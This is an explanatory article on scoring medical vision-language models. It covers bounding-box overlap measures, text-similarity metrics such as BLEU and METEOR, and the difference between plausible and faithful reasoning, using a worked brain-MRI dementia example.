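# Measuring whether a vision-language model's stated reasoning is grounded in the image: box overlap, text similarity and faithfulness

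## What is being measured: the answer, the region and the reasoning

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. In a typical medical system, an image encoder turns the scan into numerical features, an adapter converts those features into a form that a language model can process alongside the words of a question, and the language model writes a reply. Some papers use the term more broadly. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any model that processes images and text jointly, including models that only match a scan to its report. The narrower sense is the relevant one for judging reasoning, because only a model that writes text can produce an explanation.

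Medical visual question answering is the task of answering an ordinary-language question about a medical image. *Medical visual question answering with multimodal* (Noshin, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) reports that most systems picked an answer from a fixed list until early 2023, that they were writing free text by 2024, and that from 2025 the field moved towards systems that work through a series of steps before answering. Those written steps are the model's stated reasoning, also called its chain of thought. Evaluators of fixed-list systems had only the answer to mark, but a current system can also give its reasoning and a region of the image as evidence.

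The region is usually a bounding box, a rectangle that the model writes as four numbers. In an example from *MedGround* (2026), which produces training data for this skill, the left lung's box is 535, 89, 883, 638 and the right lung's is 227, 165, 482, 781. The first two numbers give the top left corner and the last two the bottom right. The left lung has the larger horizontal coordinates because doctors conventionally view such images as if facing the patient, so a model that confuses the two sides will put its box over the wrong lung.

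### A brain scan as the running example

In an invented example, a model receives one slice of a brain MRI, cut vertically from ear to ear, and is asked whether the patient has no dementia, mild dementia or moderate dementia. It draws a box on the slice, writes "mild widening of the left temporal horn" and answers "mild dementia". An evaluator scores this output against three references: a box that an expert drew on the same slice, the expert's written description, and the grade in the patient's clinical record.

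The temporal horn is a fluid-filled space that runs into the temporal lobe beside the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory. The hippocampus tends to shrink early in Alzheimer's disease, and the horn widens as it shrinks. So the sentence at least gives the right kind of reason for the answer.

Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of roughly this form in *S-Chain*. Doctors boxed the relevant regions on about 12,000 MRI slices, described what they saw, and scored the findings on standard scales of brain shrinkage. Each example ends with a dementia label. Models trained on the dataset write the same four items in the same order, as one stream of text. Each item can draw on the ones before it, so the description may well shape the diagnosis, but the order doesn't guarantee that it does.

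Le-Duc and colleagues score the descriptions by their similarity to the experts' wording, using the text-similarity measures BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore "for faithfulness and clinical plausibility". Faithfulness and clinical plausibility are different properties, and neither is the same as being right about the image.

### Four properties

Answer correctness is the simplest property and means that the model's grade matches the reference grade. Visual correctness means that the model's sentence about the horn is true of the slice. The other two properties, plausibility and faithfulness, concern the reasoning as an explanation. Their usual source is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about models that process language. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process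 that led the model to its prediction.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the gap with a system whose explanations come from a separate component trained on human-written explanations. The component becomes good at producing what a person would say, but nothing ties its text to the computation behind the prediction. A model that learns to reproduce experts' descriptions of MRI slices is only partly similar, because it writes both the description and the grade, and writes the description first.

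They also explain why it is dangerous to confuse a convincing explanation with a faithful one. Suppose a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. The clinical equivalent would be a doctor who reads about the left temporal horn in the model's explanation, looks at the image, finds the horn slightly wide, and trusts the model's grade because of a finding that played no part in it.

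Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), states that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct.

A model's output can have some of the four properties and lack others. In every row below, the model gives the same box, the same sentence and the same answer, "mild dementia", and only the facts change. The patient is 70 unless the row gives another age. The reader who judges plausibility is a neurologist who knows the patient's age and can see the slice on screen but takes no measurements.

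| The facts | Answer correct | Visually correct | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The horn is slightly wide, the patient has mild dementia, and the width of the horn led the model to its answer | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The horn is slightly wide and the patient has mild dementia, but the answer came from general shrinkage of the brain | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The horn is plainly normal, the patient has mild dementia, and the answer came from general shrinkage | yes | no | no | no |
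| The horn is slightly wide, the patient is 80 and has no dementia, and the answer came from general shrinkage | no | yes | no | no |
| The horn looks wide but measures normal, the patient has no dementia, and the answer came from general shrinkage | no | no | yes | no |
| The horn is plainly normal, the patient has no dementia, and the model mistook a nearby fissure for the horn and answered on that basis | no | no | no | yes |

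The finding about the 80-year-old is true but only weakly supports the wrong answer, because a slightly wide temporal horn is unremarkable at that age. The S-Chain annotation guidelines use a five-point scale for shrinkage around the hippocampus, where a score of 2 covers minor expansion of the temporal horn. A score of 2 counts as abnormal under the age of 75, but above 75 the threshold is 3. The guidelines also describe the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease as primarily clinical. Dementia means a decline in thinking or behaviour that interferes with daily life, which a single slice cannot show.

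For the patient whose fissure the model mistook for a horn, the model's sentence is a faithful report of a mistaken observation. The sentence is false and the grade is wrong, but the sentence correctly describes what went into the grade. A developer can therefore tell that the fault lies in how the model reads the image, not in what it infers afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that an evaluation of faithfulness should work for wrong predictions just as it does for right ones.

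In the first two rows, the patient and the output are the same, and the expert's box and description would be too, so every score that compares output with reference must also be the same. The rows differ only in what happens inside the model. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg hold that a test of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human-provided correct answers. People cannot see how the model reached its prediction (if they could, they would not need the explanation), and a correct answer records only what the model should have done. The same objection seems to apply to an expert's description of a slice.

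An explanation can also help users without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a text classifier that highlights random content words when it is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights would tend to accompany correct predictions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

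Two qualifications apply to the table. Faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, because any readable explanation leaves out part of what the model computed. For example, the width of the horn might account for some of the answer and general shrinkage for the rest. Plausibility depends on what the reader can see, so a plausibility rating means little unless we know who gave it and whether they had the image. Without the slice, the neurologist would probably find the sentence about the horn convincing even if the horn were plainly normal. Mehmood and colleagues warn about such clinically plausible statements that describe something absent from the image.

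A box can be right or wrong independently of the text that accompanies it. It can be on the left temporal horn while the sentence about that horn is false, or on the right horn while the sentence about the left one is true. The same applies to the answer and the box, where one can be right when the other is wrong, so *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* (2026) scores them separately for both general-purpose and medical models. Offering a box as evidence also implies that the region affected the model's answer. Whether it did is a question of faithfulness, which can't be determined from the box's position.

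### Two meanings of "visual faithfulness"

Papers on vision-language models often use the phrase "visual faithfulness", and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

One meaning of faithfulness comes from research on text generation. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied models that summarise news articles, and counted a summary as unfaithful wherever it contained something the article did not support. Faithfulness in this sense depends only on the input and the output, not on how the model works. A true statement can therefore be unfaithful. One of their summaries correctly places a London mayoral election in 2016, but the article never gives the year. By the same standard, if a model wrote "the patient is 70" under the MRI slice, the statement would be unfaithful even if it were correct, because the slice does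 not show the patient's age.

Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, extend this meaning to images, defining faithfulness as consistency between the visual input and the generated answer. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, apply it to stated reasoning. They call a chain visually faithful to the extent that the steps describing the image describe it correctly. In the medical literature, *I²-Med* (2026) uses the phrase the same way. Its method checks candidate words against the scan as the model writes and favours those that the scan supports, to make the reasoning more "visually faithful".

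The other meaning is causal. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies models that zoom in on parts of an image while reasoning, so that the chain contains cropped pictures as well as words. It starts from the idea that stated reasoning should reflect the actual process, and concludes that the crops and the words should each be causally relevant to the answer and each contain enough information to reach the correct one. The second requirement doesn't quite fit with the first, because it concerns the evidence rather than the model's use of it. A crop of the temporal horn might show everything needed while the model ignores it.

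*Faithful-MR1* (2026), which proposes a training method, includes both meanings in faithful multimodal reasoning, which it divides into faithful perception of the visual evidence and faithful use of it. It points out that a model may perceive something correctly and then drop or contradict it later in the chain of reasoning. By contrast, *Beyond What They Say* (Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanation faithfulness and visual grounding as separate lines of research. Le-Duc and colleagues write that the reasoning must incorporate the regions the model has located, which is closer to the causal meaning, but the measures they name for faithfulness compare the wording of one text with another.

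From here on, "visual correctness" means agreement with the image, and "faithfulness" means only whether the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer. The sentence saying that the left temporal horn is slightly wide is visually correct if the horn is slightly wide, and faithful to the extent that the horn's width helped produce the grade.

### What each kind of test compares

Accuracy compares the model's grade with the recorded grade. Overlap scores compare the model's box with the expert's box. The usual one, intersection over union (IoU), divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. IoU depends only on the boxes' geometry, so a box in the right place scores well whether the horn inside it is wide or normal.

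Text-similarity scores compare the model's sentence with the expert's. The calculation doesn't use the image, which matters only indirectly, through the expert who looked at it. If the expert wrote "slight enlargement of the temporal horn on the left" and the model wrote "mild" instead of "slight", or "widening" instead of "enlargement", the score depends on how the formula treats those differences.

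A third approach compares each step with the image and needs no reference text. The evaluator can be a clinician or a judge model, which is a model that grades another model's output. The evaluator first has to decide which parts of the reasoning can be checked this way. Uppaal and colleagues divide chains into perception steps, which report something seen, and reasoning steps, which infer something from earlier steps. "Mild widening of the left temporal horn" is a perception step. "This suggests loss of hippocampal tissue" is a reasoning step, so it makes no sense to ask whether the slice shows it. Jing and colleagues similarly separate descriptive from analytical content, then break the descriptive part into the smallest facts it contains. For the MRI sentence, these would be that there is a temporal horn on the left, that it is wider than normal, and that the widening is mild. A model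 could get the first two right and the third wrong.

Measuring plausibility requires a reader's judgment. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate the clinical plausibility and coherence of medical reasoning from 1 to 5. Other stages of its audit check whether the image supports the reasoning and whether the answer depends on it. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) makes a similar distinction outside medicine, assessing how well a rationale fits the image, how consistent it is with the model's decision, and how sensitive the decision is to the rationale.

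Tests of dependence compare the answer before and after an intervention, which is a change to the image, the region or the reasoning. An evaluator might digitally narrow the left temporal horn, replace the crop of the horn with a crop of another area, or rewrite the sentence as "no widening of the left temporal horn" and have the model continue from there. Bhowal and colleagues edit the reasoning and decide beforehand which answer the edited version implies. Requiring that specific answer is more demanding than requiring any change, because a model that merely became erratic would also change its answers.

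Comparisons of this kind come closest to faithfulness as defined above, but they do not measure it directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes every available method as a proxy that rests on its own assumptions. Two such methods can therefore give conflicting results for the same model, and the thesis treats validating them as an open problem.

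## Scoring the region: overlap between boxes

To score the region in the MRI slice, the evaluator compares the four numbers that the model wrote with the four that record the expert's box around the left temporal horn. Scoring a whole test set takes five steps:

1. Choose the reference: a box around an organ, a box around a lesion (an area of abnormal tissue), or a mask, which marks the target pixel by pixel.
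2. Extract the coordinates from the model's text and convert them to the reference's units.
3. If there are several boxes, decide which predicted box goes with which reference box.
4. Compute the overlap for each pair.
5. Average the results over all cases.

Evaluators make different choices at each step, and these choices can change a model's score severalfold. The overlap formula is the simple part, and the matching in step 3 usually depends on it.

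### Overlap for one pair of boxes

For two boxes A and B, intersection over union (IoU) is:

IoU = shared area ÷ (area of box A + area of box B − shared area)

The subtraction stops the shared area from counting twice. IoU runs from 0, for boxes that don't overlap, to 1, for identical boxes.

Suppose the expert's box is 100 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the model's box is the same size but 50 pixels further right. They share 50 × 100 = 5,000 pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000, so the IoU is 5,000 ÷ 15,000 = 0.33. The Dice coefficient, another common score, divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas, which gives 10,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.50. For any one pair of boxes, Dice equals 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU), so it adds no information beyond IoU. But Dice is higher except at 0 and 1, so the same boxes will seem better in a paper that reports Dice than in one that reports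 IoU.

The usual pass mark is an IoU of 0.5, so the shifted box fails even though it covers half of the expert's box. To pass, a 100 by 100 pixel box can be at most 33 pixels off sideways, or about 18 pixels off in each direction if it is off both sideways and vertically.

The size of the target matters even more. If a 20 by 20 pixel lesion lies wholly inside a 100 by 100 predicted box, the shared area is 400 pixels, the combined area is 10,000 and the IoU is 0.04, even though a doctor who looked inside the box would see the lesion. A 100 by 100 box placed 92 pixels to one side of a target its own size would also score 0.04, but it would miss almost all of the target. To pass a threshold of 0.5, a box centred on the small lesion can extend only about 4 pixels beyond it on each side, compared with about 20 pixels for a 100 by 100 target.

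*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) lists this heavy penalty on small objects among the ways such scores can mislead. It also points out that IoU is 0 whenever two boxes don't overlap, whether the model's box is just beside the left temporal horn or on the other side of the brain. *GroundedSurg* (2026), a benchmark for finding surgical instruments, therefore also measures the distance between the centres of the predicted and reference regions.

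### Averages and pass marks

Mean IoU (mIoU) is the average IoU over all cases. Acc@0.5 is the share of predicted boxes whose IoU with the reference is at least 0.5. Two models can have the same mIoU but very different Acc@0.5. If one model scores 0.9, 0.9, 0 and 0 on four cases and another scores 0.45 on all four, both have an mIoU of 0.45, but their Acc@0.5 is 50% and 0%. The first model's boxes are either nearly exact or miss the region entirely. The second model always points to roughly the right area but never outlines it well, which might be good enough for a doctor who will look around the box anyway. Reporting both scores helps, and showing the full distribution of IoUs would help more.

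The pass mark of 0.5 is only a convention. *An Accurate and Explainable Deep Learning System Improves Interobserver Agreement* (2022) counted a chest X-ray finding as located if the overlap exceeded 0.4, and other medical studies use thresholds from 0.3 to 0.95. The choice can greatly change a model's F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted boxes that match a reference) with recall (the share of reference boxes that the model found). In *LocAnyMed* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026), GPT-5.5's F1 score on the same images was 30.2% at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 0.2% at 0.95.

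Loose thresholds, by contrast, let oversized boxes through. At a threshold of 0.3, a 180 by 180 box centred on a 100 by 100 target passes, although it covers more than three times the target's area. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), an illustrated guide to such problems, warns of this and advises evaluators to consider image size when setting the threshold.

### Choosing the reference and reading the coordinates

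An expert marking the evidence in the MRI slice could box the temporal horn, the horn together with the hippocampus, or the whole temporal lobe. If the lobe's box is 100 by 100 and the horn's is 20 by 20, a model that boxes the lobe exactly will score 1 if the expert boxed the lobe and 0.04 if the expert boxed only the horn. So an mIoU is hard to interpret unless we know what the experts were asked to outline.

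Some datasets convert masks into boxes. Wang and colleagues draw one box around each connected patch of a mask, slice by slice. For thin or tubular structures in CT scans, they use a central point instead, because a box around a branching vessel would contain mostly other tissue. *MedSIGHT* (2026) applies the conversion to a model's output, taking boxes from the masks the model produces and scoring those boxes by mIoU on benchmarks including S-Chain.

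*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for choosing image-analysis metrics, makes IoU the default when the evaluator wants a rough outline of the target, but advises against box IoU for disconnected or tubular structures. Where only the position matters, an evaluator can check whether a single point falls inside the reference. *MedicalPatchNet*, a study of a chest X-ray classifier, scores its heat maps by the share of cases in which the map's strongest point lies inside the expert's mask. For a vision-language model, the point could be the centre of its box. A large box centred on a small lesion would then count as a hit despite its IoU of 0.04.

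Mismatched coordinate formats can make the overlap score wrong. Some models give a box's top left and bottom right corners, while *MMBU* (D'Cunha, Lozano and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of biomedical images, uses the top left corner followed by the width and height. The numbers 50, 50, 100, 100 describe a 50 by 50 box in the first format and a 100 by 100 box in the second, so a perfect prediction read in the wrong format would score 0.25. Units also vary, with some systems using pixels and others rescaling each image's coordinates to run from 0 to 1,000.

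When the program that extracts the coordinates finds none, the evaluator can score the output as 0 or leave it out of the average. If a model writes a readable box for 40 of 100 questions and those boxes average 0.5, its mIoU is 0.2 under the first policy and 0.5 under the second. Leaving failures out inflates the score of a model that often gives no readable box. Scoring them as 0 is a fairer measure of the whole system, but then a fault in the extraction program looks like poor vision in the model. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* reports that in an earlier run of its experiments, the program accepted only coordinates in square brackets and so discarded up to half of GPT-5.1's boxes in one condition. A paper should therefore report the share of readable outputs next to the mIoU.

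### Several boxes in one image

Many findings need more than one box. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) used cases from MS-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays on which radiologists drew boxes around the findings. About a quarter of the X-ray and finding pairs had two or more boxes.

Suppose an expert boxes the two lungs separately. Each box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, with a gap of 50 pixels between them, and the model draws a single box around both. If each predicted box may match only one reference box, the model's box matches one lung with an IoU of 0.4 and the other lung scores 0, for an average of 0.2. If the evaluator instead merges the expert's boxes into one mask, the model's box covers all 40,000 pixels of the mask plus 10,000 pixels of gap, and the IoU is 0.8.

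Merging can also hide a missed lesion. If the expert marks a 100 by 100 region and a separate 20 by 20 one, and the model boxes the large region perfectly but misses the small one, the merged score is 0.96. Averaging over the two reference boxes gives 0.5. Merging suits questions about total affected area, but it is the wrong choice if each lesion matters clinically.

The average also depends on which boxes it includes. Nguyen, Pham and Nguyen (2025), in *VinDr-CXR-VQA*, trained a medical model to answer questions about chest X-rays and draw boxes around the findings. They counted a predicted box as correct if its IoU with any reference box was at least 0.3. Their headline mIoU of 0.615 covers only the boxes that met this threshold. The mean IoU over all predicted boxes was 0.133. The model found 9% of the reference boxes, on images that averaged 8.3 boxes each.

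The comparison with the untrained model is also misleading. Nguyen and colleagues list the untrained model's mIoU over correct boxes as 0.036, which is impossible because every correct box has an IoU of at least 0.3. The figure is identical to the untrained model's mean over all predictions. Measured over all predictions, the improvement is therefore from 0.036 to 0.133, not to 0.615. This is a real gain, but the trained model's typical box is still in the wrong place.

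*GEMeX-ThinkVG* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses overlap as a reward during training and applies a much stricter rule. The model receives the reward only if it draws the same number of boxes as the reference and the mIoU between the two sets exceeds 0.75. A model that drew one box around both lungs would get no reward if the reference had two boxes.

### How well models score

*Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* most directly tests how well general-purpose and medical models locate things in medical images. It gives them 418 instructions, such as "Locate the liver," for 168 images from SLAKE, a public set of radiology images with boxes for organs and abnormalities. For comparison, it also scores a fixed box in the centre of every image, which can be placed without looking at the image.

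| Model | Tested | Mean IoU | Acc@0.5 | Mean IoU, smallest quarter of targets | Mean IoU, largest quarter of targets | Boxes on the wrong side, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 0.24 | 17.9% | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | July 2026 | 0.20 | 18.2% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 18 |
| GPT-5.1 | July 2026 | 0.16 | 6.9% | 0.03 | 0.31 | 42 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | May 2026 | 0.13 | 4.3% | 0.03 | 0.23 | 41 |
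| Gemini-2.5-Pro | July 2026 | 0.11 | 3.6% | 0.02 | 0.21 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | by July 2026 | 0.11 | 4.1% | 0.01 | 0.26 | – |
| Fixed centre box | – | 0.10 | 2.6% | – | – | – |
| Grounding DINO (object detector) | by July 2026 | 0.08 | 0.7% | – | – | – |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | by July 2026 | 0.07 | 2.6% | – | – | – |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | by July 2026 | 0.05 | 0.0% | – | – | – |

GPT-5.5's mean IoU is more than twice that of the centre box, and about 75 of its 418 boxes pass the 0.5 threshold, compared with 11 for the centre box. So the best models locate things better than chance placement, though most of their boxes still fail. Unreadable output explains few of these failures, because the frontier models wrote a valid box for at least 99% of queries. Both medical models score below the centre box.

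A centre box is also a weak baseline. Patients lie or stand in standard positions, so the liver is in much the same place in most images of the same type. A model could presumably score well on large organs by knowing where they usually are, without finding them in the image. A stronger baseline would use each organ's average box from other patients' scans.

Scores drop sharply on small targets. For GPT-5.5, the mean IoU is 0.44 on the largest quarter of targets and 0.06 on the smallest. According to the paper, models asked to find a lesion tend to box the whole organ around it. Part of the drop comes from the formula, since the same error in pixels lowers IoU more on a small target, but that alone can't explain an IoU of 0.06. Gemini-3-Flash is an exception and scores best on medium-sized targets.

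The last column covers queries that name a side, such as "Left Kidney". The paper counts a box as on the wrong side if its centre falls in the opposite half of the image from the reference's centre. GPT-5.5 never made this mistake, while GPT-5.1 and GLM-4V-Plus made it about three quarters of the time. A model that guessed the side would be wrong only about half the time, so these two may be taking "left" to mean the left of the picture, when it means the patient's left. This error is much more serious for a clinician than general imprecision, but an average IoU can't distinguish between them.

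D'Cunha and colleagues report results from around October 2026 for newer models. When asked to draw a box around a named target, GPT-6-Astra reached an IoU of at least 0.5 on 29.6% of items, Claude Opus 5.5 on 24.3%, GPT-6-Sol on 22.9% and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B on 1.3%. Comparing these figures with the 17.9% for GPT-5.5 on SLAKE doesn't measure progress, because the SLAKE results include none of these four models, and D'Cunha and colleagues draw on hundreds of datasets that include microscopy as well as scans.

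A model's results also vary a lot from test to test. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has a mean IoU of 0.11 on SLAKE but 0.24 on the surgical instruments in *GroundedSurg* (March 2026). Instruments have clearer edges than most organs, which may explain some of the difference. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also beat GPT-5.2 on *GroundedSurg*, where GPT-5.2 scored 0.14.

Training on boxes raises scores considerably, at least on images from the collections used in training. Wang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on about 210,000 medical examples. Its F1 score at an IoU of 0.5 rose from 10.6% to 85.6% on new images from the same collections. On collections it had not seen in training, it scored 33.6%, not far above GPT-5.5's 29.1%. YOLO26, a conventional object detector trained on the same detection data, scored 78.6% on the familiar collections and 0.8% on the unseen ones. A high overlap score can therefore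 depend heavily on learning one collection's images and its annotators' habits.

### How closely experts agree

Overlap scores treat the expert's box as correct, but another expert would often have drawn a different one. Bigolin Lanfredi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much experts differ in *REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data for localization of abnormalities*. Five radiologists read the same chest X-rays, 59 in the first round and 50 in the second, and drew ellipses around the abnormalities they found.

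The average IoU between radiologists for an enlarged heart was 0.75 in both rounds. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, it was 0.36 and then 0.37. It rose from 0.29 to 0.37 for atelectasis, or collapsed lung tissue, and from 0.25 to 0.36 for pulmonary oedema, or fluid in the lungs. Between the rounds, the radiologists discussed their disagreements and received written instructions, so unclear definitions can't fully explain the low figures. The averages cover only 11 to 33 X-rays per finding, and the radiologists drew ellipses rather than boxes, so the figures are rough guides.

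Even so, they change what a model's score means. An IoU of 0.37 would be poor for an enlarged heart, but for consolidation it is about what a second radiologist would achieve. At a pass mark of 0.5, many of the radiologists' outlines would presumably fail. Disagreement between radiologists also makes small differences between models hard to interpret. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Medical Visual Grounding via Knowledge-guided Spatial Prompts*, report a gain of 2.6% in mIoU over the previous best method on four sets of chest X-ray findings. A gain of that size might come from better localisation or from closer imitation of how one group of annotators draws boxes.

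One of the four sets uses boxes from MS-CXR, whose quality Lotfinia and colleagues checked. Two radiologists looked at 120 of the boxes, 15 for each of eight findings, and judged whether each covered the main location of the finding. One rated 58 as accurate and the other 47, and both accepted only 40. Every box for an enlarged heart passed, but almost none for oedema did. A model could therefore score badly on this dataset for locating oedema correctly, or score well for reproducing boxes that are in the wrong place.

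Dataset builders try to reduce the problem by combining several opinions. In VinDr-CXR, the chest X-ray collection behind Nguyen and colleagues' dataset, three radiologists independently labelled each training image and five reached a consensus on each test image (*Learning from Multiple Expert Annotators for Enhancing Anomaly Detection*, 2022). In *Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps*, a study of spinal fractures, four clinicians marked each fracture, and an algorithm called STAPLE merged their masks. STAPLE estimates how reliable each annotator is and weights their marks accordingly.

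A merged reference is probably more accurate than a single expert's opinion, but it hides how much the experts disagreed. Scoring the model against each expert separately and reporting the experts' agreement with one another for each finding would be more informative. Readers could then compare the model's mIoU with the agreement between experts.

### Findings without a clear region

Disagreement over oedema arises partly because it can spread through both lungs with no definite edge, so no rectangle is clearly right. General shrinkage of the brain poses a similar problem. If the model answered "mild dementia" because of that shrinkage, a box that accurately showed its evidence would have to cover most of the slice, and it would score close to 0 against an expert's box around the temporal horn. *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?* acknowledges that its organ boxes don't capture diffuse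 disease, irregular lesions or unclear boundaries, and suggests that masks or points would suit them better. A mask can follow an irregular outline, but someone still has to decide where the disease stops.

Normal findings raise a different problem, because a healthy scan has no lesion to box and the IoU of two empty regions is undefined (0/0). One solution is to box the area that a doctor would inspect. In an example from Liu, Zhao and colleagues, the question asks for the main finding in the lungs, the correct answer is that they are clear, and the evidence is a box around both lungs. A high IoU here shows that the model can locate the lungs, but it is no evidence that the model checked them for disease.

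The alternative is to let the model answer "none" when the target is absent. Wang and colleagues include this option, and the target is absent from about a quarter of their detection training examples. The evaluator can then count "none" as correct for a healthy scan and any box as a false alarm. These cases should have their own score, since averaging them with the IoUs of real lesions would mix two abilities. Leaving them out would be worse, because a model could then draw a lesion on every healthy scan without lowering its mIoU.

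### What overlap leaves open

If the reference is sound, a high IoU shows that the model marked the same place as the expert, which is useful to a doctor who wants to know where to look. But papers often treat it as evidence about the model's reasoning. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) presents GazeX, a chest X-ray model trained on radiologists' eye movements. The paper scores the model's boxes by mIoU and a related detection measure, and describes the regions it marks as "verifiable evidence artifacts". A radiologist can verify that a box is on the finding, but not that the finding led the model to its answer, and the score doesn't measure that either.

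IoU depends only on the boxes' geometry, so it would be the same if the model had answered "no dementia". The model may have boxed the temporal horn only because the boxes in its training data were usually there.

Poor overlap doesn't show that the model ignored the region, either. D'Cunha and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version of their test, in which the model has to pick the correct box from a list. GPT-6-Astra was right on 59.8% of those items, twice its rate when it had to write the coordinates itself. Guessing accounts for some of the gap, since random choice scored about 17% in the study's main comparison. The rest of the gap suggests that models can sometimes recognise the right region without being able to give its coordinates. Such a model might rely on the temporal horn and still draw its box in the wrong place.

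To test whether the region affected the answer, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the radiologists' boxes, asked the same questions again and counted how many correct answers changed.

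## Scoring the wording: BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore

BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore automatically score the sentence that accompanies the box by comparing it with the description an expert wrote for the same slice. All three come largely from machine translation research, where they measure how closely a system's translation matches a human one. They spread to radiology in large part because they are convenient. *RadEval* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology text, notes that measures of word overlap are simple to compute and need no medical annotation.

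Suppose the expert wrote "mild widening of the left temporal horn" and two models wrote:

- Candidate A: "mild widening of the right temporal horn"
- Candidate B: "the left temporal horn is slightly enlarged"

BLEU and METEOR both score A higher than B, even though B means the same as the expert's sentence and A puts the finding on the wrong side of the brain. Under the grading rubric in *RadSight* (2026), which covers questions about radiology images, an answer that names the wrong side scores 0.

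### BLEU

IBM researchers introduced BLEU in 2002 because human grading of translations was slow and expensive, as *TensorBLEU* (2025) recounts. It measures how many of the candidate's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. The phrases are n-grams, meaning runs of n consecutive words. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split both texts into tokens, which in this example are words.
2. For each n from 1 to 4, divide the number of the candidate's n-grams that match the reference by the total number of n-grams in the candidate. This gives four precisions, p₁ to p₄. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so a model that wrote "left left left left" would get credit for one "left". This rule is called clipping.
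3. Multiply the four precisions and take the fourth root, which gives their geometric mean.
4. Multiply by a brevity penalty. The penalty is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the candidate.

BLEU-4 = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Without the brevity penalty, a model could get a perfect score by writing only a few words that were likely to match the reference. BLEU-2 uses only the precisions for single words and word pairs, and takes the square root of their product.

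| | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (wrong side) | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Candidate B (correct) | 4/7 | 3/6 | 2/5 | 1/4 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both candidates have seven words, like the reference, so the brevity penalty is 1. A matches every word of the reference except "left", while B matches only "the left temporal horn" and gets no credit for "slightly enlarged".

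BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where it adds up the matches from all the sentences before calculating each precision. It is unreliable on a single sentence because the whole score is zero if any one precision is zero.

### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, set out to fix this weakness and another one. BLEU has no direct measure of recall, which is the share of the reference's words that the candidate covers. METEOR pairs up the words of the two texts and then combines precision, recall and word order:

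1. Pair identical words. Then pair leftover words that share a stem, such as "widening" and "widened", and finally pair synonyms. Each word can have only one partner. If several pairings give the same number of matches, use the one that keeps the words most nearly in order.
2. Calculate precision P (matches divided by the candidate's length) and recall R (matches divided by the reference's length).
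3. Combine them as Fmean = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P), which gives recall most of the weight.
4. Group the matched words into chunks, which are runs that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The fragmentation penalty is 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matches)³.
5. The score is Fmean × (1 − penalty).

Candidate A has six matches out of seven words, so P, R and Fmean are all 0.857. Its matches form two chunks, "mild widening of the" and "temporal horn". The penalty is therefore 0.5 × (2/6)³ = 0.019, which gives a score of 0.84. With exact matching only, Candidate B has four matches in one chunk and scores 0.57.

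Even a very generous synonym list would only bring B, the correct sentence, level with A, which names the wrong side. If the list paired "slightly" with "mild" and "enlarged" with "widening", B would have six matches in two chunks, as A does, and both would score 0.84.

Banerjee and Lavie compared METEOR with human grades of translations from seven Chinese-to-English systems. Across whole systems, METEOR's correlation with the human grades was 0.964, compared with 0.817 for BLEU. For individual sentences, METEOR's average correlation was only 0.331. A measure that ranks systems well can therefore be unreliable for a single sentence, which matters when the text is a short description of one scan.

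### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed BERTScore to recognise paraphrases. In one of their examples, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU and METEOR both give a higher score to "people like visiting places abroad" than to the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

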